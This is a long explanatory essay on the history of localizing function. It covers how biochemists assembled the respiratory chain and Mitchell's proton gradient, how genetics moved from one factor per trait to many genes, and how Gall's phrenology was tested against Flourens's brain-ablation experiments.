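These experiments are strong evidence that an iron enzyme reacts with oxygen in living cells. But Warburg called it "the respiratory enzyme", as if it carried out the whole of respiration. Poisoning it does stop all respiration, but so would blocking any other essential step. Warburg himself supplied evidence of another step when he acknowledged in his Nobel lecture that nobody had yet made the cell's fuel reduce the oxidized iron in a test tube without an enzyme that first activates the fuel.

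### Wieland's activated hydrogen

Wieland started from the metal palladium. As Hammarsten (1937), in *Award ceremony speech*, recounts, he observed that palladium can absorb hydrogen from certain organic compounds. Alcohol, for example, becomes acetaldehyde:

C<sub>2</sub>H<sub>6</sub>O → C<sub>2</sub>H<sub>4</sub>O + 2 H

This is an oxidation, although it uses no oxygen, and it is the reverse of the last step of fermentation. Wieland suggested that enzymes also oxidize food by removing hydrogen.

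The Swedish physiologist Torsten Thunberg developed a simple test for such enzymes. He put minced muscle in a tube with a possible fuel and methylene blue, a dye that loses its colour when it takes up hydrogen, and then removed the air. With succinic acid, a compound with four carbon atoms, the reaction is

succinic acid + methylene blue → fumaric acid + colourless methylene blue

The dye doesn't fade if the enzyme is missing, so the muscle must contain something that moves hydrogen from the acid to the dye. Biochemists found many such enzymes, each acting on its own fuel, and named them dehydrogenases. None seemed to need iron, although biochemists later found it in the one that acts on succinic acid.

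Wieland was right that cells oxidize food by removing its hydrogen. But many of his followers also assumed that the activated hydrogen combines directly with ordinary oxygen, forming hydrogen peroxide as an intermediate. Thunberg's experiment can't support this, because he replaced the oxygen with the dye. It shows that the enzyme can give hydrogen to something, but not what receives the hydrogen in a living cell. The assumption also doesn't explain why cyanide stops respiration, since many dehydrogenases still work in its presence.

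Warburg and Wieland had each made a direct localization. Each had good evidence that cells use his kind of enzyme, but overestimated how much of respiration it explained. Their evidence was compatible, because Warburg's kind of enzyme could act on the oxygen and Wieland's on the food.

### Szent-Györgyi and Keilin

Albert Szent-Györgyi, a Hungarian biochemist then working in Groningen, combined Warburg's poison, cyanide, with Thunberg's dye, methylene blue. According to the encyclopedia entry *Albert von Szent-Györgyi*, he used cyanide to block the activation of oxygen in minced tissue, then added the dye. The dye lost its colour, which showed that the poisoned tissue was still releasing hydrogen. Colourless methylene blue reacts with oxygen without an enzyme, so the tissue could consume oxygen again. Cyanide had blocked only the step that uses oxygen, and the dye carried the hydrogen around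 the block. In *Oxidation, energy transfer, and vitamins* (1937), Szent-Györgyi summed up the result as activated oxygen oxidizing activated hydrogen.

The two don't meet directly, however. In 1925 David Keilin, a biologist at Cambridge, used a microspectroscope, which shows the colours that a small specimen absorbs, to look at insect muscle and yeast. He saw four dark bands, which came from a pigment he called cytochrome. When he shook a suspension of yeast with air, the bands disappeared, and when the yeast had used up the oxygen, they came back. Cytochrome shows these bands when it is reduced and loses them when it is oxidized, so he was watching the cells oxidize and reduce it. (Charles MacMunn had described the pigment in 1886, but the eminent chemist Felix Hoppe-Seyler had dismissed it as a product of blood pigment.)

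Keilin then used poisons to find cytochrome's place in the chain. With cyanide, the bands stayed visible even in air, so the cells could still reduce cytochrome but could no longer oxidize it. Urethane, which inhibits dehydrogenases, kept cytochrome oxidized. These results put cytochrome between Wieland's enzymes and Warburg's. They also showed that cytochrome is a mixture of at least three pigments, which he called *a*, *b* and *c*.

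In 1931 Warburg still doubted that cytochrome was part of normal respiration. He pointed out that cells might reduce it only when they had more activated fuel than usual, which would make it a side branch. Keilin's bands alone could not rule this out. In 1934 Erwin Haas, who worked in Warburg's laboratory, measured how fast cytochrome changes in yeast and found it fast enough to account for all the oxygen the cells consume. Biochemists renamed Warburg's enzyme cytochrome oxidase because it oxidizes cytochrome, not food.

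### Rebuilding the chain

Szent-Györgyi tried to assemble respiration from its known parts. He mixed Warburg's enzyme, cytochrome, a foodstuff and its dehydrogenase, but the mixture consumed no oxygen. One missing part was a coenzyme, which turned out to be NAD, the main component of Harden and Young's coferment. Warburg showed that NAD takes hydrogen directly from the food, and so supplied some of the best evidence for Wieland's side of the process. Another missing part was a yellow dye, a flavin, which works while bound to a protein. The mixture remained inactive even with both parts added.

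Szent-Györgyi found the remaining part of the chain in four related acids: succinic, fumaric, malic and oxaloacetic acid. Minced pigeon muscle consumes oxygen quickly at first and then slows down. A little fumaric acid kept the rate high, and he could recover the acid afterwards, so the muscle was not burning it as fuel. Malonic acid, which blocks the enzyme that oxidizes succinic acid, stopped respiration almost as well as cyanide did. He concluded that the four acids pass hydrogen from food to cytochrome, and when he added them, his mixture consumed oxygen as fast as normal tissue.

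Szent-Györgyi was right that respiration in muscle needs these acids, but he had put them in the wrong place. In 1937 Hans Krebs and William Johnson proposed that they belong to a cycle. In its modern form, oxaloacetic acid combines with a two-carbon fragment made from pyruvic acid, and a series of reactions releases two molecules of carbon dioxide and restores the oxaloacetic acid. Most of the hydrogen removed in these reactions goes to NAD. The cycle explains the same experiments. A small amount of the acids is enough because the cycle regenerates them, and malonic acid stops respiration by interrupting the cycle. Szent-Györgyi's mixture could work even though his account of it was wrong, because it contained muscle granules with many enzymes that he had not separated.

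After further additions, the chain from food to oxygen runs as follows:

| Link, in order | What it does | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Dehydrogenases | remove hydrogen from the food | Wieland proposed them, and Thunberg detected them |
| NAD | takes up the hydrogen | Harden and Young detected it, and Warburg found its role |
| A flavin enzyme | takes hydrogen from NADH | Szent-Györgyi and Warburg found this type of carrier, and others later found the enzyme |
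| Ubiquinone | carries hydrogen within the membrane | Frederick Crane and colleagues, in 1957 |
| Cytochromes *b*, *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c* | pass on electrons | Keilin found *b* and *c*, and others later found *c*<sub>1</sub> |
| Cytochrome oxidase | gives the electrons to oxygen, which forms water | Warburg |

A hydrogen atom consists of a proton and an electron. The links up to ubiquinone carry hydrogen, whereas the cytochromes carry only the electrons and leave the protons in the surrounding water. Succinic acid is an exception to the order in the table, because its dehydrogenase bypasses NAD and gives hydrogen to ubiquinone.

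The chain's length is useful to the cell because it releases energy in steps. Szent-Györgyi pointed out that a cell could not use all the energy of burning hydrogen if it were released at once, and compared the chain to changing a large banknote into coins. This benefit depends on how the enzymes are connected, so a list of the reactions would not explain it. Bechtel (1986), in *Building interlevel pathways*, argues more generally that an explanation of cell energy has to include the organization biochemists discovered in the 1930s as well as the chemistry.

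### Mitchell's proton gradient

The chain explained how cells oxidize food, but not how they use the energy to make ATP. Biochemists expected the answer to resemble fermentation, in which one enzyme attaches phosphate to a three-carbon compound and another then transfers it to ADP. In 1953 E. C. Slater proposed that similar energy-rich compounds form at several points along the respiratory chain. *David Keilin's Respiratory Chain Concept and Its Chemiosmotic Consequences* (Mitchell, 1978) describes how researchers looked for these compounds for more than two decades as one candidate after another failed. They also struggled to explain why dinitrophenol, a small molecule, stops cells from making ATP but lets respiration continue, and why breaking the membrane that contains the chain has a similar effect.

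In 1961 Peter Mitchell, a British biochemist, proposed that the energy passes through a difference in protons across this membrane. In animal cells, it is the inner membrane of the mitochondrion, a compartment in which most of respiration takes place. As electrons move along the chain, its enzymes pump protons out through the membrane, which is nearly impermeable to them. The protons flow back through another enzyme in the membrane, ATP synthase, which uses the flow to make ATP. The force on the protons, in millivolts at 25 degrees, is

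Δp = Δψ − 60 ΔpH

where Δψ is the difference in voltage and ΔpH is the difference in pH, both measured as outside minus inside. For example, if the outside is 150 millivolts more positive and half a pH unit more acidic than the inside, ΔpH is −0.5 and the force is 150 + 30 = 180 millivolts.

Mitchell had almost no experimental support for his proposal in 1961. He later corrected his guesses about how many protons move and in which direction, but not the principle. In 1966 André Jagendorf and Ernest Uribe soaked membranes from chloroplasts, where plants carry out photosynthesis, in acid and then moved them to an alkaline solution in the dark. The membranes made ATP, although no light was driving their electron chain. In 1974 Efraim Racker and Walther Stoeckenius built artificial membranes that contained ATP synthase from cattle hearts and a light-driven proton pump from a bacterium. These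 made ATP in the light without any respiratory chain. The pump and the synthase came from such different organisms that they were unlikely to share an energy-rich compound, but both could act on protons. Mitchell's proposal also explains the effect of dinitrophenol, which carries protons back through the membrane so that they bypass the synthase.

Mitchell kept Keilin's chain but proposed a different link between it and ATP production. In Simon's terms, the chain and the ATP synthase are nearly decomposable, because they affect each other mainly through one quantity, the force on the protons. Mitchell reports that research sped up once biochemists studied the two separately. But they can make ATP from respiration only if the membrane around them is closed. If the membrane is torn, every enzyme may still be present and the chain may still consume oxygen, but the protons leak back without driving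 the synthase. The synthase also affects the chain. When a cell uses little ATP, the synthase soon runs short of ADP and lets fewer protons through, so the force across the membrane rises and the chain slows down.

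## How one factor per trait gave way to many genes and many effects

Unlike biochemists, who could press, filter and poison the contents of a cell, the first geneticists had no physical access to the parts they wrote about. They crossed plants or animals, counted the offspring of each kind, and inferred from the proportions what the parents must have passed on.

In 1866, Gregor Mendel published the results of eight years of experiments with garden peas. When he crossed tall peas with dwarf ones, all the offspring were tall. When these offspring self-fertilized, about three-quarters of the next generation were tall and a quarter were dwarf. In modern terms, each plant has two hereditary factors for height, one from each parent, and passes on one of them at random. One tall factor is enough to make a plant tall, so only the quarter that inherit two dwarf factors are dwarf.

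Biologists overlooked Mendel's paper until 1900. His followers then looked for similar factors everywhere, and they usually assumed that each one stood for a single trait. In *Mendelism*, Punnett (1911) called such a trait, for example tallness in peas, a unit-character, and he thought that much of a plant or animal could be described as a collection of them. The factor for tallness, which geneticists now call a gene, is whatever represents tallness in an egg or pollen grain, and each egg or pollen grain has either all of it or none of it.

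Someone who speaks of "the gene for tallness" may be claiming both that the gene determines the trait and that it lies at a particular place on a chromosome, one of the thread-like bodies in a cell's nucleus. A geneticist can be right about where a gene lies but wrong about what it does. The claim about place has largely survived. The claim that one gene determines one trait is a direct localization, and the Mendelians themselves soon found cases that didn't fit it.

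### Two white sweet peas with purple offspring

William Bateson and Reginald Punnett, at Cambridge, found the best-known case by accident. Bateson (1909), in *Mendel's Principles of Heredity*, describes crossing two white sweet peas of the same variety to see how pollen shape is inherited. One plant had long grains and the other round, but they otherwise looked alike. Each bred true to white. Their offspring were purple, like the wild Sicilian plant that garden sweet peas descend from. In the next generation, nine plants were coloured for every seven that were white.

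Bateson explained this with two factors, C and R, which a plant needs together to make any colour. One white parent had C but not R, and the other had R but not C. If small letters stand for the absence of a factor, the parents were CCrr and ccRR, and all their offspring were CcRr, with one copy of each. Each pollen grain and each egg of these offspring gets C or c, and independently R or r, so there are four equally common kinds of each:

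| Pollen (across), egg (down) | CR | Cr | cR | cr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CR** | coloured | coloured | coloured | coloured |
| **Cr** | coloured | white | coloured | white |
| **cR** | coloured | coloured | white | white |
| **cr** | coloured | white | white | white |

Nine of the sixteen combinations contain both factors. Three-quarters of the plants have C and three-quarters have R, so multiplying also gives 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16. Of the seven white combinations, three have only C, three have only R, and one has neither.

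The explanation also predicts differences between plants that look the same. Of every nine coloured plants, one should breed true, four should give coloured and white offspring in the ratio 3 to 1, and four should give them in the ratio 9 to 7. There should be five kinds of white plant. When white plants are crossed, some pairs should have only coloured offspring, some only white, and some one coloured plant for every three white ones. Punnett reports that a long series of crosses agreed closely with these predictions. Such hidden differences would be hard to explain in any other way.

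Suppose that a breeder whose only white plants lack C crosses them with a true-breeding coloured plant. She gets 3 coloured to 1 white in the second generation, as Mendel did with height, and concludes that C is the factor for colour. A breeder whose white plants lack R does the same experiment and concludes that the factor is R. Both have done the experiment properly, but each has varied only one of the two factors that the plant needs to be coloured.

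C and R together make a sweet pea red, so neither is the gene for purple. Purple also requires a third factor, B, which one of the two white plants Bateson crossed happened to carry. The second generation therefore had 27 purple, 9 red and 28 white plants in every 64. All the coloured plants are purple only if both white parents carry B, and the ratio is then 9 purple to 7 white. B doesn't make a flower purple by itself, because a plant with B is still white if it lacks either C or R.

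Punnett reported chemical evidence that flower colour comes from a colourless substance and a ferment that turns it into pigment. He left open whether the two factors were these two bodies. If they were, sweet peas resembled Harden and Young's yeast juice, which stopped fermenting if either of two fractions was missing. (In the 1940s geneticists made the connection between genes and ferments general, as "one gene, one enzyme".)

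### Epistasis, pleiotropy and modifiers

Mendel's word "dominant" describes how two versions of the same factor are related. Bateson chose "epistatic" for a factor that hides the effect of a different factor. For example, a grey rabbit has a factor for black fur and another factor, G, that turns the black to grey, so G is epistatic to black. When a breeder crosses grey rabbits with albinos, the second generation is sometimes 9 grey, 3 black and 4 albino. Nine-sixteenths have both G and C, a factor for colour, and are grey. Three-sixteenths have C without G and are black, and the remaining quarter lack C and are white whether they have G or not. Punnett compared such albinos to exposed but undeveloped photographic plates. A breeder can reveal a hidden G by crossing an albino with a pure black rabbit, which supplies C but not G, so any grey offspring must have got G from the albino. Geneticists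 now speak of epistasis whenever the effect of one gene depends on another, which includes C and R in the sweet pea.

A gene can also affect several traits, which geneticists call pleiotropy. Edith Saunders, Bateson's colleague, found that stocks (a garden flower) have hairy leaves only if they carry a factor for hairs and both of the factors that colour the flowers. White stocks in these families therefore always had smooth leaves. The two colour factors were also hair factors, and someone who had studied the leaves first might have named them that. Bateson and R. P. Gregory found that Chinese primroses that would normally have a long style (the stalk in the middle of the flower) had a short one if the flower's yellow eye was large. One factor with two effects would explain this, but so would two factors close together on a chromosome, because a plant would nearly always inherit both. To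 rule out two factors, a breeder has to raise a great many plants and check that none has inherited the large eye without its effect on the style.

A third complication is the modifier gene, which changes how strongly a trait appears without determining whether it appears. The American geneticist William Castle spent more than ten years on an experiment he first interpreted as evidence against modifiers.

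### Castle's hooded rats

Hooded rats are white, with a coloured head and shoulders and a coloured stripe down the back. If a breeder crosses them with wild rats, none of the offspring is hooded, but about a quarter of the next generation is. One recessive factor therefore decides whether a rat is hooded, but the width of the stripe varies a good deal. In *Piebald Rats and Selection*, Castle and Phillips (1914) asked whether a breeder could change the pattern by selection alone. Most Mendelians thought a factor passes unchanged from one generation to the next, in which case selection should soon run out of differences to work on.

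Castle graded each young rat on a scale on which an entirely black rat scored +6 and rats with little or no stripe had negative scores. From 1907 he bred one line from the darkest rats and another from the palest, and by 1914 he and Phillips had examined over 25,000 animals. The dark line's average rose from +2.05 to +4.13 in sixteen generations, and the pale line's fell from −1.00 to −2.70 in seventeen. Offspring of extreme parents were usually less extreme than their parents, but they fell back towards the current average of their line, which kept moving. Castle and Phillips also reversed the selection by taking rats from the sixth generation of the pale line and breeding from the darkest for six generations, which did not quite undo the earlier change.

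Castle inferred that selection had changed the hooded factor itself. His critics replied that the factor had not changed, and that he had collected modifiers, other genes that each made the stripe a little wider or narrower. In 1914 Castle and Phillips regarded this as a way of rescuing the theory of unchanging factors from the evidence. Selection experiments could not distinguish the two explanations, because both allow a line to change gradually and keep the change.

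The two explanations do make different predictions about what happens when the hooded factor is moved into other rats. Castle crossed each line with wild rats, bred the offspring together, picked out the hooded animals in the next generation, and crossed them with wild rats again. Wild rats have no hooded factor to contribute, so every hooded descendant has two copies from the selected line. Its other genes come increasingly from the wild rats. On average, half of them do after one round, three-quarters after two, and seven-eighths after three. Castle (1919), in *Studies of Heredity in Rabbits, Rats, and Mice*, gives the average grade of the hooded rats at each stage:

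| Rounds of crossing with wild rats | Dark line | Pale line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | +3.75 | −2.54 | 6.29 |
| one | +3.17 | −0.38 | 3.55 |
| two | +3.34 | +1.01 | 2.33 |
| three | +3.04 | +2.55 | 0.49 |

If selection had produced two different hooded factors, the lines should have stayed apart however often Castle crossed them. If the lines differed only in modifiers with small, additive effects, the difference should have halved with each round, to about 3.1, 1.6 and 0.8. The observed differences were fairly close to this, although Castle had only 19 third-round rats in the dark line. He concluded that, "contrary to my earlier opinion", the change was due more to the rest of the rats' heredity than to the hooded gene. He still held that selection had permanently changed a Mendelian trait, which some of his critics had said was impossible.

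The crosses can't rule out a small change in the hooded factor, but such a change could explain little. A single gene still determines whether a rat is hooded, and many others affect the extent of the pattern.

### Separating genes from traits

Thomas Hunt Morgan's group at Columbia University bred fruit flies, in which new mutations (changes in a gene) appeared often enough for the group to study many genes that affect one trait. By 1915 they knew of about 25 places on the chromosomes where a mutation changes eye colour, so a fly's normal red eye is probably the product of all these genes and others. In *The Mechanism of Mendelian Heredity*, Morgan, Sturtevant and colleagues (1915) argued that one gene can affect many traits, that one trait depends on many genes, and that geneticists who spoke of unit-characters had confused genes with traits. The unit of heredity is the gene, and a trait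 is the joint product of many genes and the environment.

On this view, a geneticist can still speak of the gene for pink eyes, but the phrase describes a difference. If two flies have the same genes except at one place, and one has red eyes and the other pink, the gene at that place accounts for the difference, but it doesn't make the eye pink by itself. Activation patching likewise can only account for a difference.

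Morgan's group could revise their account of what genes do without giving up their findings about where genes are. Their book also presented evidence that genes lie in a line along the chromosomes, and a gene's place on the map doesn't depend on how many traits it affects.

Some biologists complained that the theory was static and didn't explain physiology. Morgan responded in 1917 in *The Theory of the Gene*, where he tried to explain what geneticists meant by a factor. The critics had a point, since a geneticist who knows which mutation turns red eyes white still doesn't know how a fly makes red pigment. But Morgan's group didn't need to know that to predict the results of a cross.

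### Human height

Biometricians, who studied heredity by measurement and statistics, doubted that separate factors could explain a trait such as human height, which varies by degrees instead of falling into clear classes. The zoologist W. F. R. Weldon, one of Bateson's main opponents, was among them. According to *Genetic studies through the lens of gene networks*, R. A. Fisher resolved the dispute in 1918 by showing that many genes with small effects add up to continuous variation. This takes only a few genes. Suppose each gene has two equally common versions, and each copy of one version adds the same small amount to a person's height. One gene then gives three heights, in the proportions 1:2:1. Two genes give five, in the proportions 1:4:6:4:1, and ten genes give 21. Differences in diet and illness would blur these steps into a smooth curve.

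Fisher didn't know how many genes affect height, and nobody could find out until researchers could read the DNA of large numbers of people. They now look for common one-letter differences in DNA, called variants, that occur more often in taller or shorter people. *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face* describes a 2010 study of over 180,000 people that found 180 places in the genome that affect height. Together they explained about 10 per cent of the variation in height, although studies of twins suggest that about 80 per cent of it is inherited. *Genes and genomes and unnecessary complexity in precision medicine* reports that a later study of over 700,000 people found about 3,290 variants that explained 24 per cent.

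Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022), in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, used data from 5.4 million people and found 12,111 variants associated with height. In people of European ancestry, these account for nearly all of the influence that common variants have on height, or about 40 per cent of the total variation. The title calls the map saturated because larger samples of Europeans would add little. The number of genes involved is probably smaller than the number of variants, because several variants can affect the same gene. Each variant only marks a short stretch of DNA where something affects height, and these stretches cover about a fifth of the genome.

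### The omnigenic model

One reason so many genes affect one trait could be that the trait depends on several processes, each with its own genes. Diabetes, for instance, depends on body fat, on fats in the blood, and on the cells that make insulin. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* (2021) points out that this can't be the whole explanation, because even the level of urate in the blood, a much simpler trait, depends on a very large number of variants.

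In 2017 Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard proposed the omnigenic model, in which a small number of core genes affect a trait directly. Cells regulate their genes through dense networks, so almost any other gene active in the relevant tissue affects the core genes slightly. *Chargaff's second parity rule lies at the origin of additive genetic interactions* gives their estimate that active genes outnumber core genes by a hundred to one or more. The small effects can therefore add up to more than the large ones. For example, if each of 100 core genes contributes one unit to the variation in a trait, and each of 10,000 other genes contributes a fiftieth of a unit, the core genes contribute 100 units and the others 200.

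The 2021 study, which Pritchard co-authored, found some support for the model. Many of the strongest associations were near genes with a known role in the trait, while most of the inherited variation was spread thinly over the rest of the genome. But the traits studied were chosen because biologists already understood much of their chemistry. For height or schizophrenia, nobody has a complete list of the core genes, so it is hard to say what result would refute the model. According to *Implementing Core Genes and an Omnigenic Model for Behaviour Traits Prediction*, critics also object that the model oversimplifies complex traits and directs too much attention to core genes.

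Boyle and his colleagues had estimated that most stretches of 100,000 DNA letters contribute to height, as *A practical view of fine-mapping and gene prioritization* notes. In their height map, Yengo and colleagues instead found nearly all of the effect of common variants in about a fifth of the genome, with the variants packed more densely near genes already known to affect growth. That is less of the genome than "omnigenic" suggests, but it can still contain thousands of genes. The omnigenic model remains popular, and *The Enigma of Finnish and Sardinian Type 1 Diabetes Incidence* (2026) calls it well supported.

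For some purposes, researchers can do without knowing what any of the genes does. They can predict a person's height with a polygenic score:

score = β<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + β<sub>n</sub>x<sub>n</sub>

where x<sub>i</sub> is the number of copies of variant *i* that the person has (0, 1 or 2) and β<sub>i</sub> is the average difference in height that goes with each copy. The 12,111 variants explain about 40 per cent of the variation in height among people of European ancestry but only 10 to 20 per cent among people of other ancestries. One reason is that many of the variants don't affect height themselves. They are neighbours of the variants that do, and Europeans usually inherit the two together. In other populations the neighbours may be different, so a variant that predicts height well in Finland may predict it poorly in Nigeria.

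## Gall's organs of the mind and Flourens's experiments against them

Franz Joseph Gall, a physician in Vienna, tried to work out what each region of the brain does from the shapes of people's heads. Like the first geneticists, he could not observe the parts he wrote about at work. By the 1810s he had assigned 27 mental faculties, from the instinct to reproduce to the sense of religion, to 27 separate organs in the brain. His doctrine is now called phrenology, a name he never used. In the 1820s the French physiologist Pierre Flourens cut away parts of animals' brains and concluded that the cerebral hemispheres, the two large halves at the top of the brain, act as a single organ. Neither man's account of the hemispheres survived, but physiologists and psychologists went on arguing for more than a century about whether different mental functions have separate places in them.

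### From prominent eyes to 27 organs

As a boy, Gall noticed that the schoolmates who learned by heart most easily had large, prominent eyes. He noticed the same thing at university and did not believe it could be an accident. If a good memory had an outward sign, he thought, other talents might have one too. When he studied medicine, his teachers explained what the muscles and the viscera do but said nothing about the parts of the brain, and he came to suspect that heads differ in shape because the brains inside them do. The argument he built on this, as Young sets it out in *Mind, Brain and Adaptation in the Nineteenth Century*, runs roughly as follows:

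1. Talents and inclinations are innate.
2. They depend on the brain and on no other organ.
3. The brain consists of as many organs as there are distinct faculties.
4. The stronger a faculty is, the larger its organ.
5. The skull usually takes the shape of the brain beneath it, so a bump on the head marks a large organ.

Gall argued that some differences between people are innate, because they appear in very young children, run in families and last a lifetime. Followers of John Locke held instead that people start out alike and become different through experience. Gall also collected more evidence than anyone before him that the mind depends on the brain, and even Flourens gave him credit for this. He argued for separate organs by analogy. The liver makes bile and the salivary glands make saliva, so he saw no reason why nature should have made one undivided organ for everything the mind does.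 Separate organs would also explain why a gifted painter may be hopeless at arithmetic. The skull is soft in childhood, and Gall thought it would yield to an organ growing underneath.

Philosophers had usually divided the mind into a few general powers, such as perception, memory, judgement and will. Gall thought these powers couldn't explain how one person differs from another, because everyone has them. All bodies have weight, he remarked, but not all bodies are gold or copper. He wanted faculties that vary between people and between species. One was music, which included hearing, making and remembering it. On this view there is no general memory, only separate memories for melodies and for other things.

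Gall looked for his faculties in people with an unusual amount of some quality, including criminals, the insane and gifted musicians, and compared their heads with each other and with animal skulls. He made some of his inferences very quickly. According to Neurocritic's *How did Gall Identify his 27 Faculties?* (2016), he recognized the organ for love of offspring during a lecture, when he noticed a striking resemblance between the skulls of monkeys and women.

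Gall's list of faculties changed over time. *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum as the Organ for the Reproductive Drive* (Eling and Finger, 2019) reconstructs the early versions from notes that physicians published after hearing him lecture. At first he placed a vital force in the medulla, the lowest part of the brain, because cutting it is the quickest way to kill an animal. He placed the choice of food in two pairs of small swellings in the midbrain, because the front pair seemed larger in animals that eat meat and the back pair in animals that eat grass. In 1804 a Dutch anatomist counted thirty faculties on the list. By 1805 Gall had dropped the vital force and the choice of food, and he eventually settled on 27 faculties. York University's *The 27 faculties of Franz Joseph Gall* lists 19 that he thought humans share with other animals and eight that he thought only humans have. He put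 the highest ones, such as wit and religion, at the top of the front of the brain. He admitted that there might be others, since the skull does not show the shape of the brain's underside.

Gall gave his fullest evidence for the instinct to reproduce. He located it in the cerebellum, a smaller structure at the back of the head beneath the hemispheres. It was the only one of the 27 faculties that he placed outside the cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the hemispheres. Bulls have thicker necks than oxen, and stallions than geldings, and he attributed this to a larger cerebellum and not to the neck muscles. He claimed that after an animal loses one testicle, the opposite half of its cerebellum wastes away. He cited a young widow who felt heat at the back of her neck before her convulsions, and he noted that a tomcat bites the female's neck before mating. In a hospital he was visiting for the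 first time, he heard a woman shouting obscenities and said he would renounce all his opinions if her skull was not large at the back, and his reporter says that it was large.

### Confirming cases and empty faculties

The scene in the hospital was a weak test of Gall's claim, because he chose the patient, he knew what he hoped to find, and nobody had fixed in advance how large counted as large. Castration does make the necks of cattle thinner, but that is because male hormones build up the neck muscles.

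Suppose a school has 1,000 pupils, of whom 100 have prominent eyes and 100 learn by heart easily, and the two qualities are unrelated. About ten pupils will have both. A boy who suspects a connection will notice those ten. He is much less likely to count the 90 who have prominent eyes and ordinary memories, or the 90 who learn easily and have ordinary eyes, but he needs those numbers to know whether there is a connection. Young judges that Gall's method led him to form a hypothesis and gave him observations to support it, but no way to show that it was false. Gall also used other evidence, such as brain injuries and diseases, but Eling and Finger find that he trusted skulls most and dismissed cases that did not fit.

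Better sampling would not have fixed Gall's list of faculties, because each faculty is only a name for the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Saying that a woman loves her children because she has a strong faculty of love of offspring is, as Young says, like saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a soporific tendency, as a doctor does in Molière's play. Each entry on the list is also a direct localization, which assigns a whole ability to one organ. If writing poetry draws on many simpler operations, and some of those also serve conversation and arithmetic, there is no organ of poetic talent to find, however accurately someone measures the brain.

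The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended Gall's idea of specialized faculties in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He distinguished horizontal faculties, which serve every subject, from vertical ones, which deal with one. A single short-term memory for words, faces and tunes would be horizontal, while Gall's faculty of music is vertical. Fodor thought that the senses and language work through vertical faculties, which he called modules. A module handles one kind of input, works quickly and automatically, and has no access to what the person otherwise knows. For example, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines can make one look longer, and it still looks longer after you have measured both.

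Fodor claimed much less than Gall had. His modules supply information to general reasoning, which he thought was not modular, and none of them is a character trait such as pride or cunning. He also said little about where in the brain they lie. Psychologists still disagree about how completely the modules are shut off from other knowledge.

### A test on 5,724 heads

Gall's inference from the skull to the brain can be wrong even if the brain does contain specialized organs. Parker Jones, Alfaro-Almagro and Jbabdi (2018), in *An empirical, 21st century evaluation of phrenology*, tested it on 5,724 people aged 45 to 78 from UK Biobank, a large British health study, who had had brain scans and answered many questions about their lives. Phrenologists felt the scalp with their fingertips, but this study used a program that extracted the scalp's surface from each scan and calculated how sharply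 it curves at 40,962 points.

The Biobank questionnaires did not cover Gall's faculties, so Parker Jones and colleagues used substitutes, such as the number of sexual partners for the instinct to reproduce and the amount of beef in the diet for the carnivorous instinct. They matched 23 of the 27 faculties but left out twelve of these, mostly because they depended on occupations, such as poet, that few participants had. For the remaining eleven, they found no point on the scalp where curvature was associated with the answers, after adjusting for age, sex and the very large number of comparisons.

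Parker Jones and colleagues admit that some of their substitutes are jokes. They used time spent on light exercise to measure the sense of locality, on the theory that active people leave the house more often. A poor measure of a faculty could hide its bump, but with so many people, even a weak correlation of about 0.1 should have been visible for most of the measures. They also ran a test that did not depend on the substitutes, comparing the curvature of the scalp with the amount of folded cortex beneath it. If a large organ pushes the skull outwards, the two should be closely related. Brain folding explained at most a few per cent of the differences in curvature, and the relation was strongest around the face, where most phrenologists did not look.

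Phrenologists imagined that single folds of the brain press on the skull, which isn't quite what this second test measured. Still, if the outside of the head reveals so little about the brain, a fingertip probably couldn't find an organ there. These results aren't evidence against specialized regions in the brain itself. Parker Jones and colleagues didn't look for links between the faculties and the shape of the brain, because researchers already know of many.

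### What Flourens removed

Flourens thought that earlier experimenters had learned little because they irritated the brain with chemicals, electricity or pressure, and could not tell the local effects from the distant ones. He preferred to cut a part away and watch the animal. He worked mostly on birds, but also on rabbits, frogs and a dog. Historians disagree about his motive. Tizard, in *Theories of Brain Localization from Flourens to Lashley*, says that he mainly wanted to refute Gall. Eling and Finger say that he began with the irritability of nervous tissue, and at first seems to have admired Gall. The first report on his work, which Georges Cuvier presented to the French Academy of Sciences in 1822, supports their account, because its questions concern movement and sensation, and Gall's faculties do not appear in them.

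The table lists his main results, including one that the encyclopedia entry *Flourens, Pierre* describes, on the inner ear.

| Part damaged or removed | What the animal lost | What it kept or recovered |
|---|---|---|
| One small point in the medulla | breathing, and with it life, almost at once | nothing |
| Cerebellum, in layers | steady movement; it stumbled as if drunk | it seemed otherwise unaffected |
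| One semicircular canal of the ear | control of the head, which jerked violently in the plane of that canal | – |
| Most or all of the cerebral hemispheres | perception, judgement and will | automatic movements |
| A small part of the hemispheres | a little of each of these | often everything, after a time |

Flourens was therefore a localizer for most of the nervous system. He gave the medulla, the cerebellum, and the spinal cord separate roles, and made an exception only for the hemispheres, where Gall had put nearly all his organs. In one experiment he sliced away both hemispheres of a pigeon layer by layer. The bird's sight grew weaker with each slice, and when it disappeared, hearing and all the other faculties disappeared with it. In another he removed one hemisphere of a frog, which blinded the opposite eye, and put an obstacle in front of that eye. The frog jumped into the obstacle,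 but afterwards remembered its position and avoided it, even with the good eye blindfolded. When Flourens removed the other hemisphere, the frog jumped into the same obstacle twenty times.

Flourens drew two conclusions, and Tizard traces two principles of later holists back to them. The first, now called equipotentiality, is that every part of the hemispheres can do the work of the rest. The second, mass action, is that the loss of function depends on how much tissue is gone, not where it was. Flourens added that the faculties also return together, so if one sense comes back, they all do.

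### Why the slices could not settle the question

Gall replied at length. His best objection was that Flourens's way of cutting "mutilates all the organs at once", as Serendip Studio quotes him. If the hemispheres contained ten organs side by side, each ten millimetres deep, shaving one millimetre off the whole surface would remove a tenth of each organ and weaken all ten faculties together. A second slice would weaken them all further. Flourens would have seen this whether Gall was right or wrong. To distinguish the two theories, he needed to remove the whole depth of one region and leave the others alone, then do the reverse in another animal.

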